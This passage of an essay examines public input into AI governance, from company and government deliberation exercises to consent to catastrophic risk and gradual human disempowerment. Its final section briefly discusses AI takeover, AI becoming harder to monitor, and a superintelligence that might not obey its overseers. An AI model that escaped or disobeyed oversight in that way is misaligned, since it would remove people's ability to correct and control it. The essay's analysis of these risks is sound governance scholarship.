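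After the programme, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. In 2025 the team asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how a chatbot should respond to requests where the best answer was a matter of opinion. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

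In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants and the AI ranking model agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% only partly measures support for OpenAI's rules. The company had already trained the model on human preference data, so it might have agreed with people even where the rules were vague.

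OpenAI staff and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants had been more willing than OpenAI to allow erotica and political messages tailored to particular groups, but the company did not adopt those preferences. It pointed out that participants had judged each response separately, without weighing risks such as harm to children or mass political manipulation. This is a sensible reason for caution, but OpenAI had designed the exercise that way. It also did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

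OpenAI ranks some rules in the Model Spec above others and wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to the higher-ranked ones, so the public had less influence over the most important rules. This may be wise for a rule that prevents a model from helping someone build a weapon, but it makes the 80% agreement weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if the public rejected one of its most important rules.

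### Meta's forum and Anthropic's survey

In October 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University ran a deliberative poll in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots online. Afterwards, participants generally accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, or behave like a human, as long as it told users what it was doing. Participants gave better-informed answers than an ordinary poll would have produced, but Meta had chosen the subject and treated the results as advice, so it still made the decisions about its products.

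Anthropic later surveyed far more people in much less depth. YouGov carried out the survey, called the Public Record, with 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. Asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47% of respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, 44% chose putting safety before growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing AI development for safety.

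Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this result. The company said it would repeat the survey, and that measuring people's hopes and concerns would help companies address them. It also pointed to its own proposals for compulsory safety tests and for government power to block dangerous AI. But it did not say that any result would make it change its plans.

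The large sample makes the national percentages precise and allows comparisons between states, but respondents answered without hearing evidence or discussing the subject with anyone. Fifty people who spent three weekends learning about and discussing AI could explain what they would give up to get the rules they wanted, though their percentages would be much less precise.

### Governments' exercises

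In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, the Belgian government convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI. They met over three weekends and gave their recommendations to ministers in April. They wanted AI to assist people without replacing them, and asked for better education about it. But the EU's governments and parliament had reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel met too late to influence the main decisions in Europe's most important AI law.

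Taiwan's government asked the public a narrower question at a better time. Criminals were using AI to make fake advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to random phone numbers and chose 447 people to spend a day discussing the problem online in small groups. They supported requiring internet platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included such a requirement.

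This is the clearest case of public deliberation about AI leading to a legal obligation. The participants' decision was not binding, though, and officials already wanted to act against fraud. The discussion probably influenced the law's content and made it easier to pass, but a similar law might have passed anyway. The question was also relatively easy, since few people other than fraudsters benefit from fake advertisements.

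Local projects can ask people about things they know well. Over two years, a researcher in Montréal worked with 30 community organisations to teach an image-generating model what makes a public space inclusive. Mushkani (2026) reports in *The urban right to AI* that residents then made 2,100 judgements comparing the resulting model with the original. They preferred the new one in 700 cases and the original in 300, and had no preference in the other 1,100. Mushkani argues that cities should take such neutral answers seriously instead of forcing people to choose. Reporting only that 70% of the stated preferences favoured the new model would hide that more than half of the judgements were neutral.

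### AI representatives

Most people do not have time to attend an assembly for every decision about AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could speak for them. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, asked 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety among four priorities. When the topic was privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

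Each participant tried three methods. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played the parts of other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself.

Most participants preferred to take part in the discussion themselves, and liked having a representative better than leaving everything to a single AI system. Representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. For example, if people had rated the single system 50 out of 100 for satisfaction and direct discussion 60, they would have rated representation about 57.

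No participant talked to another human. The study therefore shows how people feel about different ways of dealing with AI, but not whether AI representatives can replace a discussion among citizens. The budgets were also only an exercise, so the results had no consequences for anyone.

The researchers ran another 5,947 discussions in which AI also played the people the agents represented. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. In a real vote, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore get more than their fair share of influence. Organisers could limit this by giving everyone the same model and message length.

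Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This would help because many decisions about frontier models depend on secret test results. But people would have to trust an agent to represent them without being able to fully check its reasons, and that agent might be built by a company with an interest in the decision.

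### Does participation lend legitimacy without giving up control?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation that ran from manipulation to citizen control. She classed consultation as tokenism when people had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. Critics of AI companies similarly argue that a company that consults the public can claim its AI reflects the public's values, which may make regulation seem less necessary, while the company still decides what to train and sell.

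| Exercise | What the organiser promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, June 2023 | To listen to the results | A published response |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | To train a chatbot on the rules | An experimental model, and one new principle for Claude |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | To treat the results as advice | Published results |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | To consider the results | Some changes to the Model Spec |
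| Anthropic's Public Record, 2025–26 | To publish the results and repeat the survey | No announced change of plans |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | To receive recommendations | Recommendations to ministers |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | To use the results in making policy | A legal duty for internet platforms |

None of these exercises let participants make a binding decision. They are all near the bottom of Ovadya and colleagues' scale, although Taiwan's had a larger effect than its formal power would suggest. Reber says many online platforms for democratic participation offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". This criticism also applies to most of the companies' exercises, in which participants voted or ranked answers without talking to one another.

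The organisers were fairly open about these limits. Huang and colleagues called their work a small and imperfect part of what was needed, and warned that it could do harm by distracting people from the need for public input into companies' governance. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project described the exercise as a pilot and argued that public input is crucial because AI will widely affect how people work and communicate. Anthropic said in a policy memo that such input can reveal blind spots in a model's design. The disability principle supports this claim, since the company's staff had not thought to include it.

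Anthropic also had a practical reason to start small. It could hardly promise to obey a public constitution before it knew whether a model trained on one would work. Its researchers found the training so complicated that they doubted they could have done it without help from the people who invented the method.

This was a good defence in 2023, but it has become weaker. The experiment showed that a model could follow public rules without losing ability, and two years later OpenAI was still deciding by internal review which of the public's preferences to adopt. The disability principle is also poor evidence of how much power companies will share, because Anthropic gave up little by adopting it and it reduced bias in the company's model. A better test would be whether a company accepts a public decision that delays a product or costs it money. A company could start by naming in advance a few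 questions on which it would accept the public's answer.

### Who chooses the voting rule?

Even a company that wanted to obey the public would have to decide how to combine people's different preferences. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of this problem. Suppose three people rank three rules for a chatbot, A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever rule the company chooses, a majority would prefer another.

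The way votes are counted can also decide who is represented. For example, participants might have to choose ten principles, with 60% supporting one set of ten and 40% supporting a completely different set. If the ten most popular principles win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional method would give the majority six and the minority four. The method used for Collective Constitutional AI would reject all twenty if the software recognised the two camps as opinion groups, because no principle would have support in both. Each method is defensible, but whoever chooses among them has a large influence on the result.

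*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using social choice theory throughout the development of AI. Researchers in this field state precisely what a fair method of making group decisions should do, such as count everyone's vote equally, and then check which methods do so. Bachmann and colleagues would apply such tests to decisions about what data to collect, how to label it, what goals to train a system for and what rules it should follow. They acknowledge that most people are not experts in these matters, so the public might need time to deliberate or organisations to represent it.

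Mathematicians can show that a method treats some people unfairly, but they cannot make a company use a better one. Mathematics also cannot determine who should have a vote. For instance, the participants in Collective Constitutional AI were all American, although people in many countries use Claude.

### Whether to build, and how fast

The first decision on Bachmann and colleagues' list is whether anyone should develop an AI system for a given purpose. The companies' exercises started after that decision. According to OpenAI, its 2025 study covered parts of the Model Spec such as expressing uncertainty, showing empathy, and refusing requests politely. All of them concerned how a model responds. Participants could say how a chatbot should discuss politics, but not whether OpenAI should train a more capable one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless says that collective alignment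 will "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves.

Companies have good reasons to ask the public about AI's behaviour first. Most people can judge whether an answer is fair or rude, while a decision about a training run depends on technical evidence that experts dispute and companies often keep secret. But members of citizens' assemblies regularly deal with difficult subjects after hearing from experts on several sides. A company also has a commercial reason not to give the public a chance to stop its next product.

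In Anthropic's Public Record, respondents could choose three of several remedies, and 27% chose slowing development. Others may also want a slowdown but have put legal liability, safety and independent watchdogs first. When polled directly about speed, most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but those respondents did not have to consider the downsides of a delay or whether other countries would also slow down.

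An assembly could examine both questions. Its members could hear from people who expect a catastrophe, from people who expect AI to cure diseases, and from experts on China and on verifying agreements. They could then say what evidence they would want before a developer trained a much more capable model. Their answer would have little effect unless the sponsor could act on it. A company could promise to apply the answer to its own training runs, but its competitors could continue theirs, so only governments could carry out a recommendation to slow the whole industry.

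## Should the public decide?

The public has a strong claim to decide how much danger AI developers may impose on everyone, and a much weaker claim to decide whether a particular safety test works. People who argue about public control often have different decisions in mind, and the phrase "democratising AI" adds to the confusion.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase. Democratising use means making AI tools easy for many people to obtain. Democratising development means helping more people build and modify AI. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, for example through taxes or a "windfall clause" that commits a company to donate part of its profits if they exceed about 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over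 whether, how and by whom AI is built, used and shared.

Giving the public access to AI can conflict with letting the public decide how it is released. Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, objected to leaving powerful technology to "a centralised, unelected entity". The release let more people use and develop the technology, but Stability AI was also unelected and had made an irreversible decision for everyone.

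The public might also prefer less access. Few people apart from pharmaceutical researchers need an AI system that discovers drugs, and a criminal could use the same system to design poisons. Seger and colleagues point out that a society could restrict the tool and still share the medicines widely. They conclude that governance comes first, because wide access is desirable only if the people it affects would choose it. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* similarly treats a fair and equal way of making collective decisions, rather than access, as central to democracy.

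### Consent to risk

Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts risks that individuals choose, such as eating fatty food, with risks that others tend to impose on them, such as a gas plant near their homes. Superintelligence would be an extreme case of an imposed risk, because it could endanger people who had never used AI, and they could not escape it by moving.

Many philosophers think people have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed, according to *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024). Taken literally, this right would forbid most ordinary activities, including driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk. One answer is that people may impose a risk as part of a fair system that also benefits those at risk. Pedestrians put up with traffic partly because they need deliveries and ambulances. AI developers can make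 a similar case by pointing to new medicines. But AI companies still largely write their own safety standards, unlike drivers, who have to follow speed limits set by others.

If 60% of voters accept a risk of extinction, the other 40% face it without having consented. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this risk as a threat to the right to life, which obliges states to regulate AI. A majority cannot simply give up that right on a minority's behalf. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, and no society could function that way. A workable version would give everyone a say in the limits and would not expose some people to danger only for the benefit of others. This is a good argument for public limits on catastrophic risk, but it gives the public no particular claim to decide minor design choices, such as how a chatbot greets its users.

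### Everyone a decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but foreigners have no democratic way to influence the project. A frontier AI developer could affect just as many people, and it may not know in advance whom it will harm.

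Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, gave the principle its best-known modern wording but saw that it could lead to strange results. He recalled a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in American elections because the results affected them so strongly. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts an even broader conclusion, that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

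*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it defeats the principle's purpose of deciding who belongs in which electorate. This objection is serious for decisions about schools or roads, but it matters less for superintelligence, because a risk of extinction affects everyone and there is no need to divide people into electorates. The difficulty is practical, since no world electorate exists.

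A vote is only one kind of influence. Fung and Gray also mention a right to speak in a public body and a law requiring decision-makers to consider the effects on outsiders. An American law could, for instance, require developers to assess the danger to other countries and let foreign governments comment. That would give outsiders much less than an equal say, but a country could do it without a world parliament.

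#### People who do not exist yet

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision must take part in it. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (Tännsjö, 2007) sets out the objection that this is impossible, because political decisions affect future people, who cannot vote or comment.

Tännsjö replies that political decisions do not affect people in the distant future in the ordinary sense. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive owes their existence to it. As long as their lives are worth living, they cannot complain that another policy would have been better for them, because under that policy they would never have been born, and if humanity died out, nobody would exist to complain.

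This reply preserves the principle, but it leaves out what many people consider the worst part of extinction, the loss of all later generations. Tännsjö accepts that a decision can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. He concludes that voters deciding about the distant future must try to work out what is right, because adding up their own interests will not settle the question. The principle applies more simply to children who are already alive. They have more years to lose than most voters, and they depend on adults to speak for them.

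### Private power and local knowledge

Another argument for public control is based on the power AI companies already hold. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that, without public participation, unaccountable elites may control AI. It also argues that people have a claim to take part because their data helped produce the technology. *From technology to democracy* says that concentrating decisions among experts and companies risks a "democratic deficit".

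Private companies regularly make decisions that affect other people, usually without a public vote. Customers who dislike a bakery can go to another one, but nobody can opt out of a world that contains superintelligence, so its developers owe the public a justification that a baker does not. Seger and colleagues compare the danger with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which they blame largely on BP's cost-cutting. The comparison shows why private power needs checks, but an independent regulator or a court could provide some of them without direct public participation.

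The public may also know things that experts miss. *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, an essay from the Open Government Partnership, an alliance that promotes open government, cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. The system often assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. People with irregular work could have pointed out the mistake. The case supports listening to the people a system affects, but because an elected government ran Robodebt, it doesn't show that democratic decisions can always be trusted.

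Condorcet's jury theorem gives a more general reason to consult many people, and also shows when it is a bad idea. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a question with a correct answer. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. Large groups are therefore useful when their members know something relevant, as welfare recipients did about their own pay. On a technical question that most people misunderstand, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely.

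### Ignorance, injustice and delay

Critics of public control are right that most people know little about AI. Ovadya and colleagues reply that many decisions about AI depend heavily on values, and that deliberation can help participants learn what they need to know. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, likewise argues that good collective decisions about AI need both technical expertise and input on values from public-interest groups. Mushkani proposes that residents decide the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and that experts work within them.

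This is a good reply, but facts and values are harder to separate than it suggests. A voter with sound values may mistakenly vote to accept a risk that she would reject if she knew more, because she wrongly believes that companies can always switch off a dangerous system. Public decisions about catastrophic risk should therefore come after people have heard evidence, which is a reason to prefer a citizens' assembly or a legislature's hearings to an opinion poll.

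Majorities can also be unjust. They might vote for AI that spies on a religious minority, or ban a tool that disabled people depend on. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* criticises the idea that there is an authentic majority who know what is good, and that democracy means making everyone else go along with them. Democracies already try to limit the danger of unjust majorities through constitutional rights and independent courts. That danger is not a reason to leave the decisions to companies, because a board of directors can be unjust too.

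Speed is a harder problem, because AI companies release new models faster than parliaments pass laws. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* says that a tiny share of AI budgets could pay for rapid public input. Money would help organisers recruit people faster, but participants would still need just as much time to understand the evidence.

A better answer is to decide the rules in advance. Parliaments set the standard of proof for new drugs, and a regulator applies it to each application, without a parliamentary vote on every drug. The objection that public decisions take too long is strong against a vote on every AI model. It is much weaker against a standing limit on risk, with an official who can stop a dangerous project at once and justify the decision afterwards.

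One country's vote does not bind its rivals. This limits what a vote can achieve, but an American company's decision would not bind Chinese companies either. The public also has a claim to be heard on whether to accept more danger to stay ahead of a rival.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the best-known case against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand for broader participation has weak foundations, and that such participation duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it causes injustice. He adds that it has moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that concern its supporters. He would instead make the government bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

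*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains why Himmelreich thinks the case for public participation in AI has weak foundations. Participation takes time and money, so it needs a justification. It would be justified if AI coerced people, had a pervasive effect on their lives, or drew them into new systems of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these things by itself. For instance, when a judge uses software to help decide a sentence, it is the court that coerces the defendant, as it did before it had the software.

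Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that people cannot avoid it, which they regard as a broader kind of coercion. This stretches the word "coercion" too far, because people cannot avoid electricity either, and that does not give them a claim to help design every power station. The possibility of catastrophe is a better reply, since a training run that might kill everyone would have a pervasive effect even if no court or bank ever used the resulting model. Himmelreich's argument is therefore much stronger for software in existing institutions than for the development of superintelligence.

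The same distinction helps answer Himmelreich's objection about duplication. A medical regulator can already examine an AI system that diagnoses cancer, so a separate citizens' panel might add little. But no American federal agency has to approve a frontier training run, so a panel reviewing those runs would not duplicate an agency's work. This gap could justify a new agency that answers to elected politicians, which would fit Himmelreich's remedy.

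His concern about resources is also reasonable. If participation means attending long meetings without pay, people with free time will have more influence than people with two jobs. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing participants at random and paying them. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that not everyone needs to take part. They want representative groups with real power, which would have to include the power to refuse a system altogether.

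Other supporters of participation make similar concessions. *Power to the People?* (2022) says that democratic institutions and laws are better suited to some decisions, especially where the state will enforce the result. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) calls eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, but accepts that democratisation may have drawbacks.

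The two sides are closer than Himmelreich's title suggests. Both could accept a system in which a legislature sets limits, an agency enforces them, and randomly chosen citizens advise. They would still disagree about how far to trust existing institutions. Himmelreich's approach works only if those institutions respond to the public, and companies can lobby a legislature for years. A citizens' assembly is harder to lobby because its members do not need campaign money, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds that institutions have become very good at recording what communities say without being bound by it.

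### Which questions belong to whom?

The arguments point to different people for different questions.

| Question | Kind of question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model copy itself to outside computers? | Technical | Independent testers |
| How easily could a thief steal it? | Technical | Security specialists |
| May employers use AI to watch their staff? | Values | The legislature, within constitutional rights |
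| Who should receive the profits from automation? | Values | Voters, through elections |
| What chance of catastrophe is worth taking for a given benefit? | Acceptable risk | The legislature, after informed public deliberation |
| If the evidence is unclear, must the developer prove safety or the regulator prove danger? | Acceptable risk | The legislature, after informed public deliberation |

The last two questions require value judgments, though companies often treat them as technical because they involve probabilities. An engineer can calculate that a bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing, but that doesn't settle whether a town should strengthen it or spend the money on a school. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson counts the belief that experts should make decisions about risk instead of lay people among the most harmful misconceptions in the field. Experts are entitled to opinions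 about acceptable risk, but their technical knowledge gives those opinions no special authority.

### A training run with a 2% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a developer wants to train a much more capable model, and a panel of experts estimates a 2% chance that it will kill everyone. The experts expect another year of safety work to lower the chance to 1%. The model might also greatly speed up medical research. Should the government permit the training run now?

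Experts can explain what evidence supports the 2%, which tests could change it, and why they expect a year's work to help. They should also report how much they disagree. The average is 2% whether ten experts all say 2% or nine say 1% and one says 11%, but in the second case somebody has to find out whether the tenth expert has noticed something the others missed.

Even a figure that all the experts accept may be less reliable than it looks. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that exact probabilities are usually a simplification, because real decisions rarely resemble throwing dice. Experts can also disagree widely. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked about the welfare and rights of AI systems, one expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk as described was nonexistent, while another thought catastrophically bad decisions on the subject were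 reasonably likely in the 2030s.

Experts can also compare the average number of deaths. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 166 million deaths on average. Waiting a year would halve that, saving 83 million lives on average. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so waiting would save more lives even if the model could have prevented all of those deaths.

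But no calculation can show that average deaths are the right measure, and Hansson lists this belief as another myth. People can weigh the risks differently without making a technical mistake. Someone who cares about future generations may think extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. A patient with a fatal disease might prefer a 2% chance of catastrophe to waiting for a cure that would come too late.

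The choice of comparison can also make the same risk look outrageous or ordinary. America's Environmental Protection Agency has used a standard of one in a million over a lifetime of exposure, which Econlib traces to the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to find a number that was practically zero. A 2% risk is 20,000 times as high. But Econlib also says each of us has roughly a one in a million chance of dying every hour, so 2% is also the risk of dying during a little over two years of ordinary life. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but the second is misleading because ordinary deaths leave other people alive.

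Whether forbidding a training run reduces the risk of catastrophe can depend on what a rival does. Suppose the domestic run has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a foreign company will carry out its own run, with a 4% chance, whatever the first country does. Forbidding the domestic run would then reduce the combined risk from about 6% to 4%. But if a safe success at home would persuade the rival to stop, forbidding the domestic run would raise the risk from 2% to 4%. Experts on the rival could help judge which case is more realistic, though they might not know.

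The government should also consider how often it will face the same choice. If it permits ten independent runs, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. A legislature should limit the total risk over several years, because a limit on each run alone would let the total grow with every new run.

On these figures, the government should make the developer wait unless it has strong evidence that waiting would let a more dangerous rival go first. That conclusion depends on the experts' estimates and on a judgement that a year of faster medical progress is not worth an extra 1% chance of extinction. Voters could accept all the estimates and still reject that judgement.

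Even a unanimous American vote to go ahead would express the wishes of only about 4% of the people at risk. Americans could refuse without anyone else's consent, because other countries have no right to make them build the model. Before allowing the training run, an American government should at least show other governments the experts' evidence and give them time to object.

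## Could people still steer AI that is more capable than they are?

People might keep some influence over AI that is more capable than they are, but they would have to arrange most of it in advance. After a sudden takeover they would presumably have none. They could also lose their influence slowly, even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

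As AI replaced people in the economy and government, it would weaken their influence over both. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly produce what people want. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and companies would have less reason to make things for them. Governments would need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that ruin the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas even if no people believed them.

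This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to manage without AI later. Governments could in principle restrain the companies, but companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.

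Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In the other, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs, which could end in extinction. They believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

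### A state that no longer needs its workers

A hypothetical government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. When it cancels an election, half the workforce goes on strike for three months. The strike costs the government about $10 billion, a tenth of its annual revenue. To break the strike, it has to rely on police officers who may have friends and relatives among the strikers.

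Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now collects $300 billion, mostly from AI companies and only $12 billion from workers. The same strike would cost it $1.5 billion, or 0.5% of its revenue. Drones do much of the policing. The government can afford to pay everyone a generous income, so people may well live better than before. But they have lost two ways of making the government back down, and they depend on a payment it could stop.

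Redistribution would therefore solve poverty by making people more dependent on the state. They could still vote, but a government would have less to fear if it ignored the result.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need their citizens less. The evidence from these states is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general tendency. Ross and a colleague replied that the damage began only around 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil revenue from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and has remained one.

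Strong institutions can evidently survive a windfall, as Norway's have. But even Norway needs its citizens to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so no existing country shows what would happen if a state hardly needed its people.

### Would ownership and law protect people?

One objection is that people who own the machines can keep their influence without working. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that living among far more capable robots would be like choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect property. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time if robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves.

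Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop working. Governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. However, the younger people who still work and staff the courts expect to retire themselves, which gives them a reason to protect pensioners. AI systems would not expect to become human, so they would lack that reason to protect people.

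Laws can also protect one group's property and not another's. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples, often in breach of treaties. Hanson's argument is weaker if AI systems could easily distinguish human property from their own, because they might then take it without making their own less secure.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich by owning capital, but doubt that this would keep them powerful. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. The example also partly supports Hanson, because many aristocrats stayed rich, and the House of Lords could block most legislation until 1911. Ownership and law may delay the loss of influence for generations, but mainly for people who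 own a lot, and most people own few shares or none.

### Could loyal AI represent people?

If AI did what its users wanted, each person could have a representative as capable as anyone else's. People already use lawyers this way without understanding much law. The AI could also warn its users that they were losing influence and suggest what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their proposals.

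But representatives that are loyal to individuals may still produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose a hundred companies each ask a loyal AI system whether to replace their staff. Each system correctly answers that the company will lose business if it doesn't, so all the companies replace their staff, and their former employees can no longer afford their products. To prevent this, the representatives would have to negotiate agreements that bind everyone, and somebody would have to enforce them. A rich company could also afford a better representative than a poor person. Loyal AI would help a great deal, but it would not solve the problem without good institutions.

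### Is the process likely to go that far?

Other critics doubt that AI will replace people so thoroughly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. That is questionable, because a society losing jobs and influence might slow AI down. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that even artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments and companies will still need people, who will keep some power to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that institutions limit AI's power.

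Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made a similar argument based on AI's effects so far in a lecture at Harvard. He said that people who expect AI to sideline humans would have predicted much higher unemployment from today's AI than has occurred, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He acknowledged that he could be wrong, and that autonomous AI companies might undermine many basic principles of liberalism if they outcompeted human ones.

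Ball has found a failed prediction, but a slow start is not strong evidence about how the process would end. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining human workers more productive, then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages would fit both that model and Ball's view, so people might not find out which was right until they had lost much of their bargaining power.

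### When the less capable direct the more capable

Voters regularly direct experts who know far more than they do. In Britain, elected ministers set an inflation target, and a Bank of England committee chooses interest rates to meet it. Few voters could choose the right rate, but they notice when prices rise, and economists outside the Bank can tell them whether its decisions make sense. Parliament can change the Bank's powers, and everyone expects its officials to obey.

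People could similarly set goals for AI and let it choose the methods. This would be harder when the results were difficult to see or the harm took decades to appear. People would also need independent experts who could criticise the AI, and those experts might have to be AI systems themselves. They could be least sure that the AI would obey. Bank officials are citizens who depend on the same courts and police as everyone else, but a superintelligence might not depend on them.

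Shareholders usually know less about a company than its managers do. They protect themselves by hiring auditors, paying managers partly in shares, and electing directors who can dismiss them. These methods sometimes fail. Enron's executives hid enormous debts from investors before the company collapsed in 2001, and OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman but could not keep him out. The methods work as well as they do because auditors and judges are about as capable as managers, and because there are other managers to hire.

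People could try to create the same balance with AI by using some systems to supervise others. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes well-aligned AI can stay ahead of misaligned AI and keep it too weak to endanger the world. Barak also thinks that people would quickly lose control on the present path, and that his approach would require a cap on the speed of progress, which he does not know how to impose. The supervising systems would have to be trustworthy as well as capable, and AISI's findings suggest that AI is becoming harder to monitor.

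Hinton prefers the example of a baby and its mother, which he has called the only case we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would keep caring about people after it surpassed them. He said he did not know how to do this technically.

Hinton is right to look for a safeguard that doesn't depend on the weaker party's power. A baby can't force its mother to do anything, but it gets its way because she wants it to thrive. If developers could give AI a reliable motive of this kind, it might work however much more capable than people AI became. But evolution produced parental care over millions of years, and some parents still neglect their children. Developers would have to produce that motive deliberately, with training methods that don't let them choose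 an AI system's goals precisely.

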